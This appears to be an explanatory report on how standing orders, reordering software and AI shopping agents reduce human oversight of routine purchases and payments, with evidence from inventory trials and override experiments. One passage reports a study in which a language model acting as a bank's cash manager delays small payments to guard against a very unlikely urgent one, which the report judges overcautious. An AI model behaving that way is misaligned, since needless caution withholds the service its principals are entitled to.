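# Loss of human oversight when automated systems handle routine purchasing, logistics and payments

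## What does a person decide in a routine transaction, and which of those decisions have been automated?

A routine transaction is a purchase, stock order, shipment or payment that recurs often, is usually small and follows a familiar pattern. Households make them for groceries, rent, electricity and phone contracts, and firms make them for stock, parts, freight and suppliers' invoices. People used to decide each one as it came up. Over several decades, banks, retailers and software companies have built systems that carry out these transactions without anyone deciding at the time. They include standing orders and direct debits, subscriptions, automatic reordering in shops and warehouses, and software that pays invoices. Since late 2024, technology and payment companies have been adding AI agents, which use a language model to plan and take actions, such as placing an order, toward a goal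 that someone gives them. Buying and selling in which these agents search, choose or pay on behalf of a person or firm is called agentic commerce.

All of these are forms of delegation, which means giving a system authority to decide or act within stated or assumed limits. The worry is that people will lose oversight, the ability to see what a system does, judge it, and stop or reverse it in time. People delegate routine transactions because each one takes time and matters little, and for the same reason they seldom review them. How much oversight they lose depends on which decisions the system takes over, so it helps to look separately at each decision in a single purchase.

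### Six steps, at home and in a shop

A purchase has six steps: noticing a need, choosing the item and the seller, authorising the payment, paying, checking the result, and disputing any error. A household buying washing powder goes through them almost without thought. Someone lifts the box and guesses from its weight that it will run out before next weekend. At the supermarket they pick a brand and a size, perhaps after noticing that the usual one costs a pound more than last month. They authorise the payment by tapping a card at the till. Authorisation is the act or standing permission that makes a payment count as the payer's own. Machines then move the money from the buyer's bank to the shop's, as they have for decades. At home someone checks that it is the right powder and that the box has not split, and if something is wrong, they return it or ask the bank to reverse the charge.

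The grocer who sold that box goes through the same steps, spread over weeks and several people. The manager walks the aisle, sees four boxes left and remembers that the students come back on Monday. She chooses a wholesaler and a number of cases, and signs the order. An assistant counts the cases at the back door against the delivery note. When the wholesaler's invoice arrives, a bookkeeper compares it with the order and the delivery note, and the shop pays at the end of the month. If a case is missing, somebody phones for a credit. The manager authorises the purchase when she signs the order, and the bookkeeper authorises the payment when she releases the money. Firms often give those two jobs to different people to guard against fraud and mistakes.

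### What older systems take over

A standing order tells the payer's bank to send a fixed sum on fixed dates. A direct debit gives the payee permission to collect sums that may vary. In both cases the person still chooses the supplier, but does so only once, and authorises the payments once instead of each time. The payer can still check and dispute payments, but neither arrangement requires it. That matters more with a direct debit, because an electricity company can give notice of a higher amount and collect it even if nobody reads the notice.

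A subscription to washing powder also removes the need to notice when the powder is running low. A box comes every six weeks because that was a reasonable guess when the customer signed up. If the children leave home and the household uses less powder, the boxes keep coming at the same rate.

Automatic reordering measures the need instead of assuming it. In the simplest version the shop's system keeps a running count of stock from deliveries and till sales, and places an order when the count falls to a set level, the reorder point:

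reorder point = average daily sales × delivery time in days + safety stock

If a grocer sells an average of three boxes of a product a day, delivery takes four days and the manager wants six boxes in reserve, the system reorders when its stock count falls to 18 boxes (3 × 4 + 6). It then sends the wholesaler an order for, say, two cases of twelve. Larger retailers replace the average with a forecast that allows for seasons and promotions. A person still chose the product, the wholesaler, the order size and the reserve, but the manager no longer checks the shelf before each order. If thieves have taken nine boxes, the system may count 20 when the shelf holds 11, and so not reorder.

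In straight-through invoice payment, the last stage of the shop's purchase, no person handles the invoice between its arrival and its payment. The software compares the order, the delivery receipt and the invoice. If the shop ordered 24 boxes at £4 each, received all 24 and was invoiced for £96, the software schedules the payment. If the invoice is for £98 and the firm tolerates a difference of one per cent, the software holds it for the bookkeeper. A transaction that a system sets aside for a person because it falls outside the rules is called an exception. The software does the checking as well as the paying, and the bookkeeper sees only the mismatches. The software doesn't check whether the shop needed the goods, so an invoice for unneeded powder will pass if the records agree.

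### From a fixed instruction to a goal

Every system described so far carries out an instruction that somebody wrote in advance. In the International Monetary Fund note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) describe the arrival of agents as a shift from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay". In a traditional payment, the user gives an explicit instruction and the payment system checks it against set rules. With an agent, the user instead gives an objective and some constraints. In their example, a buyer asks for the latest book on some subject, from any platform, at the best price, as soon as it comes out. The agent works out when and where to look and compares merchants' prices.

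According to one history of the field, AI has helped to judge payments since the 1980s, when American Express used a program of if–then rules to help decide whether to authorise credit, while people still started the payments themselves. This is right about AI, but direct debits were starting payments without anyone's attention long before language models existed, so agents are new mainly in automating the second step, choosing.

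The request "keep us in washing powder and don't overpay" leaves open whether liquid will do, whether a three-month sack is a bargain or a nuisance, and how much is too much. A subscription avoids these questions by buying the same box at whatever price the seller now charges. An agent has to decide them, and it may do so well, by changing brand when the price jumps as a careful shopper would, or badly, by changing to a powder the household dislikes. Davidovic and Tourpe add that language models sample their output from probabilities, so the same request can bring different results on different occasions. A manager who has read a reorder rule knows what it will do next month, but can predict much less precisely what an agent will do from reading its request.

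Actual products mix rules and interpretation. In May 2026 the Chinese payment service Alipay introduced delegated buying on Taobao, a large shopping site. The user asks an AI assistant for, say, leggings at a target price, selects one of the items it offers and verifies their identity. The system then watches the price and places the order once it falls to the target. The Paypers' *Alipay AI Pay launches delegated purchasing on Taobao* compares this to the automatic payment of utility bills, with a price target in place of the billing date. The comparison is fair because the language model helps the user choose, and a plain rule could do the rest. Each permission covers one purchase, so it is a narrow case of a mandate, a recorded permission that states what an agent may buy or pay, within which limits and for how long.

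*支付宝推出三大“AI收”能力，机器狗也能自己买单* (李, 2026) reports that Alipay announced at a conference in Shanghai in September that users would also be able to authorise agents to buy on a regular cycle, when a price drops below a target, or when a product comes on sale or back into stock. At the conference, a robot dog, with its owner's authorisation, got a price, placed an order, paid and carried the goods back.

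Side by side, the arrangements divide the six steps like this:

| Arrangement | Noticing the need | Choosing item and seller | Authorising | Paying | Checking | Disputing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing order or direct debit | Calendar or payee | Person, once | Person, once | System | Person | Person |
| Subscription | Calendar | Person, once | Person, once | System | Person | Person |
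| Automatic reordering | System | Person, once | System, under a person's rule | Separate process | Person or scanner | Person |
| Straight-through invoice payment | Plays no part | Plays no part | System, if the records match | System | System | Person, for exceptions |
| AI agent with approval | Person or agent | Agent proposes | Person, each time | System | Person | Person |
| AI agent with advance permission | Agent | Agent, within a goal | Person, once | System | Person | Person |

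### Levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out a ten-level scale for dividing work between a human and a computer. It runs from level one, where the human does everything, to level ten, where the computer decides and acts without involving the human.

Most purchasing systems fall between the two ends of the scale. At levels two to four, an app lists all the washing powders on sale, narrows them to three, or recommends one. At level five, it fills the basket and places the order once the person approves. At level six, it acts unless the person objects within a set time, as when a subscription service emails that the box will ship on Thursday unless the customer skips it. At level seven, it makes the purchase and then notifies the household. At level eight, it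 reports the purchase only if the person asks, and at level nine, only if it is programmed to.

A single level of automation turned out to be too coarse a description of a whole system. In 2000 Sheridan, with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, proposed that designers should set the level separately for gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. A direct debit is highly automated in carrying out the payment but does not help the payer judge whether the electricity contract is still a good one. A price-comparison site gathers and analyses information but leaves the purchase to the visitor. The grocer's reordering system, if the manager must sign each order, is highly automated in counting and calculating but reaches only level five in acting.

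The scale classifies systems by their design, but people's habits can change the level at which a system works in practice. A bank that lists every direct debit on a monthly statement runs a level-seven system, which works like level eight for a customer who never opens the statements.

### Oversight, control and agency

A household or firm that moves up these levels can lose several different things, which people tend to confuse in everyday speech. One is oversight, the ability to see, judge and stop transactions. A shop manager has oversight if she receives a list each morning of the orders that will go out at noon, understands it and can strike lines off, even if head office picked all the products and suppliers.

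Control is the power to decide what to buy, from whom, at what price and when, either directly or by setting rules. Someone who sets up a subscription for one brand, at no more than £9 a box, every six weeks, and never checks it again has kept much of their control but given up oversight.

Agency is a person's capacity to form, act on and revise their own choices. A parent exercises agency when a child's rash makes them wonder about the perfume in their washing powder, read about it and switch to an unperfumed brand. Someone whose AI agent has chosen the powder for five years may have all the settings needed to make the same change but no longer have any view about washing powder to act on.

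### How far AI agents had come by late 2026

OpenAI made the first large attempt to sell through a chatbot and later retreated from it. Its Instant Checkout, launched on 29 September 2025, let users in the United States buy from sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy without leaving ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), the user tapped a "Buy" button and confirmed the order, shipping and payment details, and the merchant handled the rest. Users could buy only one item at a time. OpenAI said that more than a million merchants on Shopify, a platform that runs online shops, would soon be added.

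On 3 March 2026, Shopify's president told investors that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* (2026) dates the removal of ChatGPT's Instant Checkout to the next day. OpenAI gave its official reason on 24 March in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), saying that the first version lacked flexibility, so merchants would use their own checkouts while OpenAI focused on helping people find products.

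Sales had also been poor. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) reports that Etsy did not receive many orders. At Walmart, the conversion rate (the share of visits that end in a purchase) was three times lower for items sold inside the chatbot than for items that required a click through to Walmart's site. Walmart's Daniel Danker thought customers did not want to buy one item separately from the rest of their cart, and feared getting five boxes when they wanted one delivery. Retailers were dissatisfied too, because they wanted coupons, loyalty points, live stock figures and the chance to show shoppers other products. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* (2026) cites a March 2026 survey in which regular users of AI answer services in the US, UK and Canada named completing a purchase as the thing they did there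 least.

The accounts agree that demand was weak, but the retailers have an interest in keeping their customers to themselves, and Walmart's comparison was not an experiment, since the two groups of items may have differed. The accounts are also little evidence of whether people would let an agent buy unsupervised, because Instant Checkout had the user confirm every step. It removed some form-filling, a small part of authorising and paying, but made shoppers buy items separately. That is a bad exchange for routine goods, because people rarely shop for something like washing powder alone.

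The companies tried again in the autumn. Search Engine Journal's *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout To AI Mode In Canada* (2026) reports that on 4 November Google launched checkout in Canada within its AI search mode and Gemini app. Shoppers pay with Google Pay, and the retailer remains the seller. The short list of sellers was Lululemon, Shoppers Drug Mart, the department store Simons and some Shopify merchants, according to Deschamps (2026) in *Google AI lets Canadians buy from Lululemon, Shoppers Drug Mart*. The service already ran in the United States, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands AI Mode Purchases To US, Australia, and India* found that Google's help page now also covered eligible merchants in India, Australia and the UK.

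OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November. It works through "dots", the company's always-on agents. Users must subscribe to ChatGPT Pro, be at least 18 and have an eligible US card, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, letting AI agents pay for purchases*. Only a limited group of those subscribers had access at first (MediaNews, 2026). Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a substitute card number so that neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real one, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. Because the user approves each purchase, the wallet is at level five on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. However, OpenAI expects to let users approve purchases in advance within set limits, and Walmart announced a similar option in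 October.

Some sellers refuse agents altogether. In September, Amazon blocked purchases by Muse, an agent from Meta, MediaNews reports. A Mastercard executive qualified the claim that the payment system is ready by saying that merchants can turn agents away before they reach a website, according to MarketBeat's *Mastercard Sees Healthy Q4 Spending, but Stronger Dollar Adds Revenue Headwind*.

Mastercard is well placed to see how much agents buy. On its earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, its chief executive said volumes were not yet significant overall but were rising every week, according to The Paypers (2026). The company listed card payments between businesses among its future opportunities. In early December, its head of investor relations still described the activity as not yet material. Surveys also suggest that few shoppers use agents to buy things. About 8% have done so,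 Caila Schwartz of the software company Salesforce said in KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*.

Much larger numbers circulated after the holiday sales, but they measure purchases made by people. Adobe, a software company, reported that Cyber Monday visitors who came to US retail sites from AI services were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) explains that Adobe counted people who clicked on a link in an AI tool and then did their own buying. etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) compares Adobe's result with data from the analytics firm Quantum Metric that point the other way. Over the five days before Cyber Monday, 3.01% of visits from AI tools ended in a purchase, against 3.82% of all retail visits. Quantum Metric also found that automated shopping agents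 placed far fewer orders than human buyers.

China is further along. Alipay's AI payment service passed 100 million users in February 2026 and had recorded 300 million transactions by late May, according to FashionUnited's *Alipay introduces artificial intelligence payment infrastructure* (2026). These are the company's own figures, and they include orders that a person gave by voice on the spot, so they cannot be used to work out how many purchases went through with nobody watching, though at least some were designed to. In late 2025 the research firm Forrester argued that agentic payments did not yet exist, because an agent would have to start and complete the payment with no explicit human intervention. Vorniceanu (2026) repeated that judgement in January. Alipay's delegated buying on Taobao comes closer to that standard than anything Forrester had considered, since the order goes out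 hours or days after the user has put the phone away, although the user still picks the item and sets the price.

Forecasts are far above present volumes. Bain's *2030 Forecast* (2025) estimated that agents could account for 15% to 25% of US e-commerce by 2030. *US Ecommerce 2026*, by Canaves at the research firm EMARKETER, projects in its base case that AI-driven sales will grow from 3.2% of US online retail in 2026 to 15.8% in 2030. "AI-driven" covers more than purchases made by agents.

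In a separate EMARKETER scenario, agents carry out the whole purchase, from detecting the need to service after the sale. Full adoption would lift US online sales nearly 12% above the baseline by 2030 (Lamb, *How End-to-End Agentic Commerce Could Affect Ecommerce Sales*). The largest gains in the scenario are in food, drink and household supplies. The total of almost $2 trillion in *End-to-End Agentic Commerce Could Push US Ecommerce Sales to Almost $2 Trillion* (EMARKETER, 2026) covers all US e-commerce under that scenario, including purchases people would still make themselves. The scenario assumes that the present obstacles of trust and technical standards have been resolved (EMARKETER, 2026, notes to the forecast).

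## What is gained by taking people out of routine transactions?

The case for delegating routine transactions, whether to a reorder rule or to an AI agent, starts from the cost of attention. Checking a transaction takes time, and most checks find nothing wrong. If a bookkeeper costs her firm $40 an hour and spends six minutes on an invoice, the firm has paid $4 for the check whether or not she finds a mistake. When software pays the invoice without her, the firm keeps the $4 and loses the mistakes she would have caught. So a review pays for itself only if

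p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the transaction contains an error, d is the chance that the reviewer catches it, L is the loss she avoids by catching it, and c is the cost of the review.

Suppose that a bookkeeper's review costs $4 per invoice, one invoice in 200 is wrong, and she catches 60% of errors. If an error costs the firm $300, her review saves an average of $0.90 per invoice (0.005 × 0.6 × $300), so the firm should drop it. If an error costs $5,000, the review saves an average of $15 and should stay. With these illustrative numbers, the review breaks even when an error costs about $1,333.

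L is the size of the loss, which can differ greatly from the size of the invoice. If a wholesaler overcharges by $30 on a $6,000 order, L is $30. If the firm pays the whole invoice twice and the wholesaler then goes bankrupt, L is close to $6,000. If a phone call would recover the money, L is little more than the cost of the call. Greater reversibility (how easily and cheaply someone can undo a transaction) therefore weakens the case for checking beforehand.

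Better software also reduces the value of human review. Once a program has compared each invoice with the order and the delivery receipt, a bookkeeper who is as skilled as before has fewer errors left to find.

The rule measures only the attention saved. Automation can also improve decisions or make ones that nobody had time to make, and most published measurements concern these two benefits.

### Bargaining with small suppliers

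A large firm's major suppliers typically make up 20% of its suppliers and receive 80% of its purchasing budget. Buyers negotiate with these major suppliers and offer the rest standard terms, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*. Negotiating a small contract may cost more than it saves. A 5% discount on a contract worth $10,000 a year is $500, which may be less than the cost of the two days a buyer needs to get it.

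Walmart used a chatbot from Pactum to bargain with these small suppliers. Walmart's managers and buyers first decide which concessions they would trade, such as earlier payment for a discount. The chatbot then presents the options to a person at the supplier, without the buyer taking part. The software is deterministic, so it cannot offer a deal outside the terms it was given. For many of these contracts, the chatbot replaced a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so much of the gain comes from bargaining that did not happen before.

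MIT Sloan Management Review puts Walmart's average savings at 7% to 10%. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* quotes a lower figure from Pactum itself, which said its technology negotiated with 2,000 suppliers simultaneously and saved Walmart 3% on average. The two figures may cover different contracts. The higher one comes from case research without a control group, so it does not show what a human negotiator would have achieved with the same suppliers.

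Comparisons of online auctions with manual negotiation have a similar weakness. The shipping company Maersk reports saving 7% to 8% on $1 billion of annual spending through automated negotiations, mostly online auctions among suppliers. But Maersk's managers and buyers chose which deals to auction, presumably those that suited an auction. Auctions also bring in more bidders (Walmart has had up to 150 suppliers in one event of about two hours), and some of the saving must come from that extra competition.

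A lower price moves money from the supplier to Walmart, but other trades, such as a discount for earlier payment, can leave both better off. For a small supplier that borrows at 12% a year, being paid 60 days sooner is worth about 2% of the invoice. Paying that early costs a large buyer that borrows at 5% about 0.8%, so any discount between 0.8% and 2% benefits both companies. Walmart's suppliers also received better termination terms and chances to sell more, and 83% of those surveyed liked being able to make a counteroffer. Some of the gain goes to the software company. Genuine Cable Group, an American firm preparing its own chatbot, agreed to pay its provider out of the savings, which gives the provider a reason to count savings generously.

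Firms differ in when they require human approval. Walmart's system agrees replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without it, while at Maersk a person approves the final agreement, according to MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*.

### Ordering stock

Amazon has run the best-designed trials. In *Deep Inventory Management* (2022), Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues trained a neural network to decide how much of each product to order. They simulated its orders using two years of past demand, prices and costs, then adjusted the network to increase the revenue from sales minus the cost of stock. They assumed that order size does not affect demand, so they could use past records to calculate what a different order would have earned. When a product had been out of stock, they estimated the missing demand from visits to its web page.

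In a 26-week trial, 10,000 products were randomly assigned to the new system or the existing one. The new system held about 12% less stock, give or take 6 percentage points, and revenue did not detectably change.

A follow-up, *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023), allowed for suppliers who deliver only part of an order or send it in several shipments. In two further randomised trials, each covering thousands of products over several months, sales rose by 3.4% and 1.8%, and stock by 11.1% and 3.3%. The earlier trial freed money and warehouse space for the retailer, whereas in these two the retailer earned more by keeping more in stock, which also helps customers who would otherwise have found the product missing.

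The control group in all three trials was already automated, so the trials compare a newer algorithm with an older one and do not measure the effect of removing people. The same is true of the recent results from China. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that by October 2025 set orders for every product Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall site, more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. A neural network sets a target stock level, and the order is the target minus what the warehouse already has or expects, which makes the system's decisions easier to interpret than an order quantity alone. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) describes a related approach at Amazon, which builds known features of good ordering rules into the network.

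Alibaba compared its results for April 2025 with a simulation of how its old algorithms would have performed that month. Stock was lower by one day's sales for imported goods and two days' sales for domestic ones, with no distinguishable difference in how often products ran out. Assuming 5 billion yuan of stock, the company estimated a reduction of 350 million yuan, which would save 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs, or less than 0.3% of the stock's value. An earlier pilot had cut stock by 9.5 days, but Alibaba had chosen products with serious inventory problems for it, and some of those would probably have improved anyway.

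At JD.com, another Chinese retailer, *ORPR* (2025) tested a different model on 331 snack products for 30 days. Relative to matched products, stock fell by four or five days' worth of sales, depending on the method of comparison. Managers chose the products, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

The best comparison with people comes from an older Alibaba study. Buyers there could ignore an algorithm's recommendations until the company tried making the recommendations final. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the algorithms ran out of goods less often than the buyers did while holding less stock. Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* adds that the algorithms did best on slow-moving goods, such as toilet brushes, where a buyer's time brings in the least. A buyer who had managed up to thousands of products now managed 70% fewer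 and could concentrate on the ones that sold every day. The researchers, three of whom worked for Alibaba, estimated a gain of $19 million to $31 million a year on goods with sales of $10 million a day, or roughly 0.5% to 0.8% of sales.

Some of the attention saved on routine transactions goes to the automated systems themselves. Xie and colleagues report that Alibaba's earlier learned system needed a dedicated team of algorithm scientists, while its simpler forecasting models needed engineers and one or two scientists. Spread over a million ordering decisions, this is still little work per decision.

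*Rethinking Supply Chain Planning* (2025) measured time saved more directly by testing an assistant built on a language model. The assistant cut the weekly time spent processing and analysing data by about 40%, and the share of demand that stock could meet rose by 2% to 3%. Planners remained involved, so a firm can save much of the time this work takes without giving up human control of the final decision.

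### Paying bills

Automatic payment saves a household a few minutes per bill and prevents forgotten payments. Suppose, for illustration, that someone pays 50 bills a year by hand, spends three minutes on each, and forgets one, which brings a $30 late fee. Switching to automatic payment would save them $30 and two and a half hours a year. Comparing people who pay automatically with people who do not would not reliably measure the real saving, because those who pay automatically may already be better organised, or may have signed up just after a fine.

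The $30 late fee the household avoids is income the company loses, but the time the household saves takes nothing from anyone else. The company also gains because it gets paid on time and chases fewer debts, and it may gain more if customers spend more once they stop noticing the payments. The household saves money only if its account holds enough to cover the bill. Otherwise, automatic payment may just replace the late fee with an overdraft charge.

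### Managing a bank's cash

Banks make large payments to each other through systems that settle each payment individually and immediately. A bank needs money in its central bank account to make these payments. It can borrow that money against collateral or receive it from other banks during the day. Keeping a large balance is expensive, but a bank with too little has to delay payments. Computers already handle the simple cases, such as small, non-urgent payments, using fixed rules.

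In the Bank for International Settlements working paper *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested whether a general-purpose language model could do more of a bank's cash management. They asked OpenAI's o3 model to act as a bank's cash manager in three invented situations and ran each prompt ten times. In the simplest, the bank has $10, two $1 payments are waiting, and an urgent $10 payment may arrive in the next period. The model delayed both small payments in all ten runs.

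In another situation, the bank had payments of $1 and $2 waiting, a 90% chance of receiving $2 and a 50% chance of having to make an urgent $10 payment. The model usually sent only the $1. Aldasoro and Desai call this not fully optimal, because the model neither kept the whole $10 nor made full use of the money likely to arrive. The model gave the same answer in nine runs out of ten, and in eight out of ten when it was deciding how much money to set aside at the start of the day.

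Aldasoro and Desai conclude that banks could automate routine cash management and perhaps cut costs, but they did not measure any savings. The model's consistency is also poor evidence that its decisions were good. When they lowered the chance of an urgent $10 payment to 0.1%, the model still delayed both small payments, totaling $2, in seven runs out of ten. They read this as prudence, but delaying $2 for certain to avoid a 0.1% chance of delaying $10 makes sense only if delaying a dollar of the urgent payment costs at least 200 times as much as delaying a dollar of the others.

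### What the break-even rule leaves out

The rule treats each transaction separately, but automated errors tend to repeat. If someone enters a wholesaler's price wrongly, every later invoice can be wrong in the same way, and a reviewer who notices the first error can prevent the rest. Suppose the mistake adds $3 to each of 2,000 invoices. A $4 review would save only $3 on the invoice reviewed, but the errors together cost $6,000. Checking one invoice in a hundred would cost $80 and would almost certainly expose the mistake, if the records the reviewer sees reveal it.

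Those spot checks also supply the numbers in the rule. A firm knows that one invoice in 200 is wrong only because someone has checked. If everyone stops checking, the firm will keep using the old figure after a supplier or the software has changed.

People make repeated errors too. During the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021, Alibaba's human buyers reacted to shortages by placing larger orders. Suppliers took longer to fill them, so the products that people managed were out of stock more often, Chicago Booth reports. Replacing many buyers with one algorithm removes that shared panic, but a mistake in the software could affect all the products it manages. Davidovic and Tourpe raise the same concern for payments, where many automated systems could react the same way across whole markets.

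Reviews that find nothing also give people practice. A bookkeeper who has seen thousands of correct invoices can better judge an unusual one, but the rule gives no value to reviewing the correct ones. JD.com's experience suggests that software can benefit from people's practice too. The model in *ORPR* ordered too cautiously before a big sales promotion because most of its training came from ordinary weeks. The team corrected it with a small set of decisions by human experts. In a test on data from a past promotion, the model's costs were 9.9% below those of the existing system before the correction and 11.2% below after it. If nobody at the company orders for promotions by hand any more, the company will run out of new expert decisions to train the model on.

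A firm would normally count only its own losses in L. A buyer that underpays a supplier by $300 loses nothing until the supplier complains, so a review that would catch the underpayment looks worthless. A bank that delays its payments saves on collateral while other banks wait for the money, and they may then delay their own payments. Aldasoro and Desai note that in extreme cases such delays can end in gridlock. Harm to a business relationship is harder to price. A Thunderbird business school teaching case on automated negotiation at Walmart and Maersk lists maintaining supplier relationships among the difficulties, along with balancing automation against the need for personal contact.

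The rule also assumes that time spent deciding is a burden. For someone who likes choosing cheese at the Saturday market, c is negative, and an agent that orders the same cheese at the same price makes them worse off. The same person may be delighted never to think about washing powder again, so a firm or an app cannot infer the value of choosing from the price of the goods.

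## Do people who overrule an automatic ordering system make it better or worse?

Many firms don't fully automate ordering. Their software proposes each order, and a manager accepts or changes it. An override is a person's change to a decision that an automated system proposed. If overrides usually improve orders, a firm that takes its managers out of the process loses money as well as oversight. If they usually make orders worse, they also waste the managers' time. Field studies in shops, forecasting departments and warehouses have found both results, and together they give a fair idea of where to expect each one.

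### How the software works out an order

The simple reorder rule described earlier leaves a person to pick the reserve and the order size. Many systems instead order up to a target level, as Alibaba's does. In the standard version they need a forecast of demand, a record of stock and the lead time, or delivery time. The target is

S = μT + zσ√T

Here μ is average daily demand and σ is its standard deviation, which measures how far daily sales usually are from the average. T is the lead time plus the review interval (the time between orders), because today's order has to last until the next one arrives. μT is the demand the shop expects over that period, and zσ√T is the safety stock. Good and bad days partly cancel out, so the uncertainty over four days is only twice that over one day. The firm chooses z based on how often it is willing to run out. If demand follows a bell curve, a z of 1.65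 is enough in about 95% of periods.

Suppose a shop sells an average of 20 boxes of washing powder a day, with a standard deviation of 6. It orders every two days and delivery takes two days, so T is 4. Expected demand is 80 boxes, the safety stock is about 20 (1.65 × 6 × 2), and S is about 100. If the record shows 55 boxes and no delivery is on its way, the software orders 45.

A variant of the rule is to order only when stock is low, which saves on deliveries. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026), a paper on language-model assistants for stock control, gives the example of waiting until stock on hand and on order together fall below 35 units, then ordering enough to bring the total to 150.

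### When the stock record is wrong

Now suppose the shelf holds only 10 boxes, because thieves took some and a driver left a case at another branch. The software still orders 45, when the right order is 90. The shop then has 55 boxes to meet expected demand of 80, and its chance of running out rises from 5% to about 98%.

Sales alone will not correct the record, because the 45 missing boxes can't be sold and so stay in the count. The shop's real stock therefore stays 45 below the target. With average demand, the shop will keep losing roughly 25 of every 80 sales until somebody counts the boxes. If the software also updates its forecast from sales, the lost sales lower the forecast and the orders shrink further.

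Anyone who walks down the aisle can see the gap on the shelf. A better forecast would not help, because the error is in the stock count. But the manager has an advantage only if she walks the aisle. If she reviews orders on a screen in the back office, she sees the same incorrect count of 55 that the system uses.

The same limit applies to a language model that takes over her job. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes agents that take a formula's proposed order and adjust it for expected demand, using general knowledge and the product description. In one version, the agent revises its decision after a person comments on it. Such an agent may account for higher sun cream sales in July, but in a shop it would take its stock figure from the same faulty record.

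### What store managers know

Managers also know things about their shops that the software leaves out. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010) studied orders, shipments and sales for 19,417 item-store combinations in five supermarkets of one chain. Managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quiet ones. The pattern of changes suggested that they were allowing for the work of unpacking and shelving goods and for the extra sales that fuller shelves could bring, neither of which the automated system took into account.

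The researchers then built a rule that learned from the managers' changes and applied them automatically. It did better than the managers, spreading the handling work more evenly with a similar amount of stock. The managers had improved on the system, but the chain did not need them to keep making the same correction by hand. A rule can learn this way from a problem that recurs every week, but not from a one-time event such as a street festival.

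Li, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, studied a chain that installed a recommendation system in some stores but not others. The software was basic and forecast demand from a moving average of past sales. Service levels, which measure how reliably a store can meet demand from stock, rose by 2.9% without additional stock, and managers spent 36.5% less time a day on ordering. Managers often ordered popular items before the system recommended it, or increased the quantity. They told interviewers that they expected rises in demand that the system had not yet detected. They tended to postpone orders for slow sellers for fear of being left with the goods.

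The study compared stores that had the system with stores that didn't, so the gains reflect the combined effect of the software and the overrides. The managers' explanations may also make their decisions look better than they were. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a talk abstract on a field experiment with store managers, describes much the same postponing and rushing as non-compliance caused by behavioural bias. To find out whether overrides reflect knowledge or bias, a firm has to block them at random and compare the results.

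### Two experiments with opposite results

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car-parts retailer. Stores in this trade can stock only a small share of the available parts. *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, in FM magazine, describes a retailer that supplies nearly half a million parts but whose average store has room for about 25,000. In the experiment, software recommended withdrawing certain parts from certain stores, and merchants, the staff who manage the product range, could choose to keep them. For each of 4,397 parts, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of the stores concerned and the merchants in the rest.

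The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, but they raised profits on parts with growing sales and lowered them on mature and declining ones. The software has little sales history for a new part, while a merchant may know that the cars it fits are reaching the age when they need repairs. The difference between new and older parts is the firmer result because it held in all the robustness checks, while the average loss was significant only at the 10% level in several.

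Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, report the opposite average effect from an experiment at a spare-parts chain. Letting merchants change the demand forecast before it went into the stock algorithm raised profitability by 4.92% compared with automation alone. The algorithm still weighed the profit on a sale against the cost of holding stock, whereas merchants in the 2020 experiment overturned the final decision. That may explain the difference, since someone can know a lot about coming demand and still be poor at weighing profit against holding costs. But the 2020 experiment covered only parts that the software had marked for withdrawal somewhere, so the products also differed between the two experiments.

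The gain in 2025 came mostly from high-margin products. Kesavan and colleagues ranked 17,476 products by the total margin each had earned the year before. The top fifth, about 3,500 products, supplied 97% of the net gain. Products between the 20th and 40th percentiles earned less when merchants intervened. Yet among established products, the 24 merchants changed the forecast for 82% of those with high margins and 79% of those with low margins. Most of that work was probably not worth doing under the break-even rule for reviews, because a merchant who left the bottom four fifths alone would lose only 3% of the gain.

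The same research explains algebraically why a merchant with real information can still make a forecast worse. Let ε be the software's error and η the merchant's change. Leaving aside any constant bias, the variance of the error after the change is

Var(ε + η) = σ²(ε) + σ²(η) + 2 Cov(ε, η)

The change adds variance of its own, σ²(η), and it helps only if it offsets the software's error strongly enough, which means

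Cov(ε, η) < −½ σ²(η)

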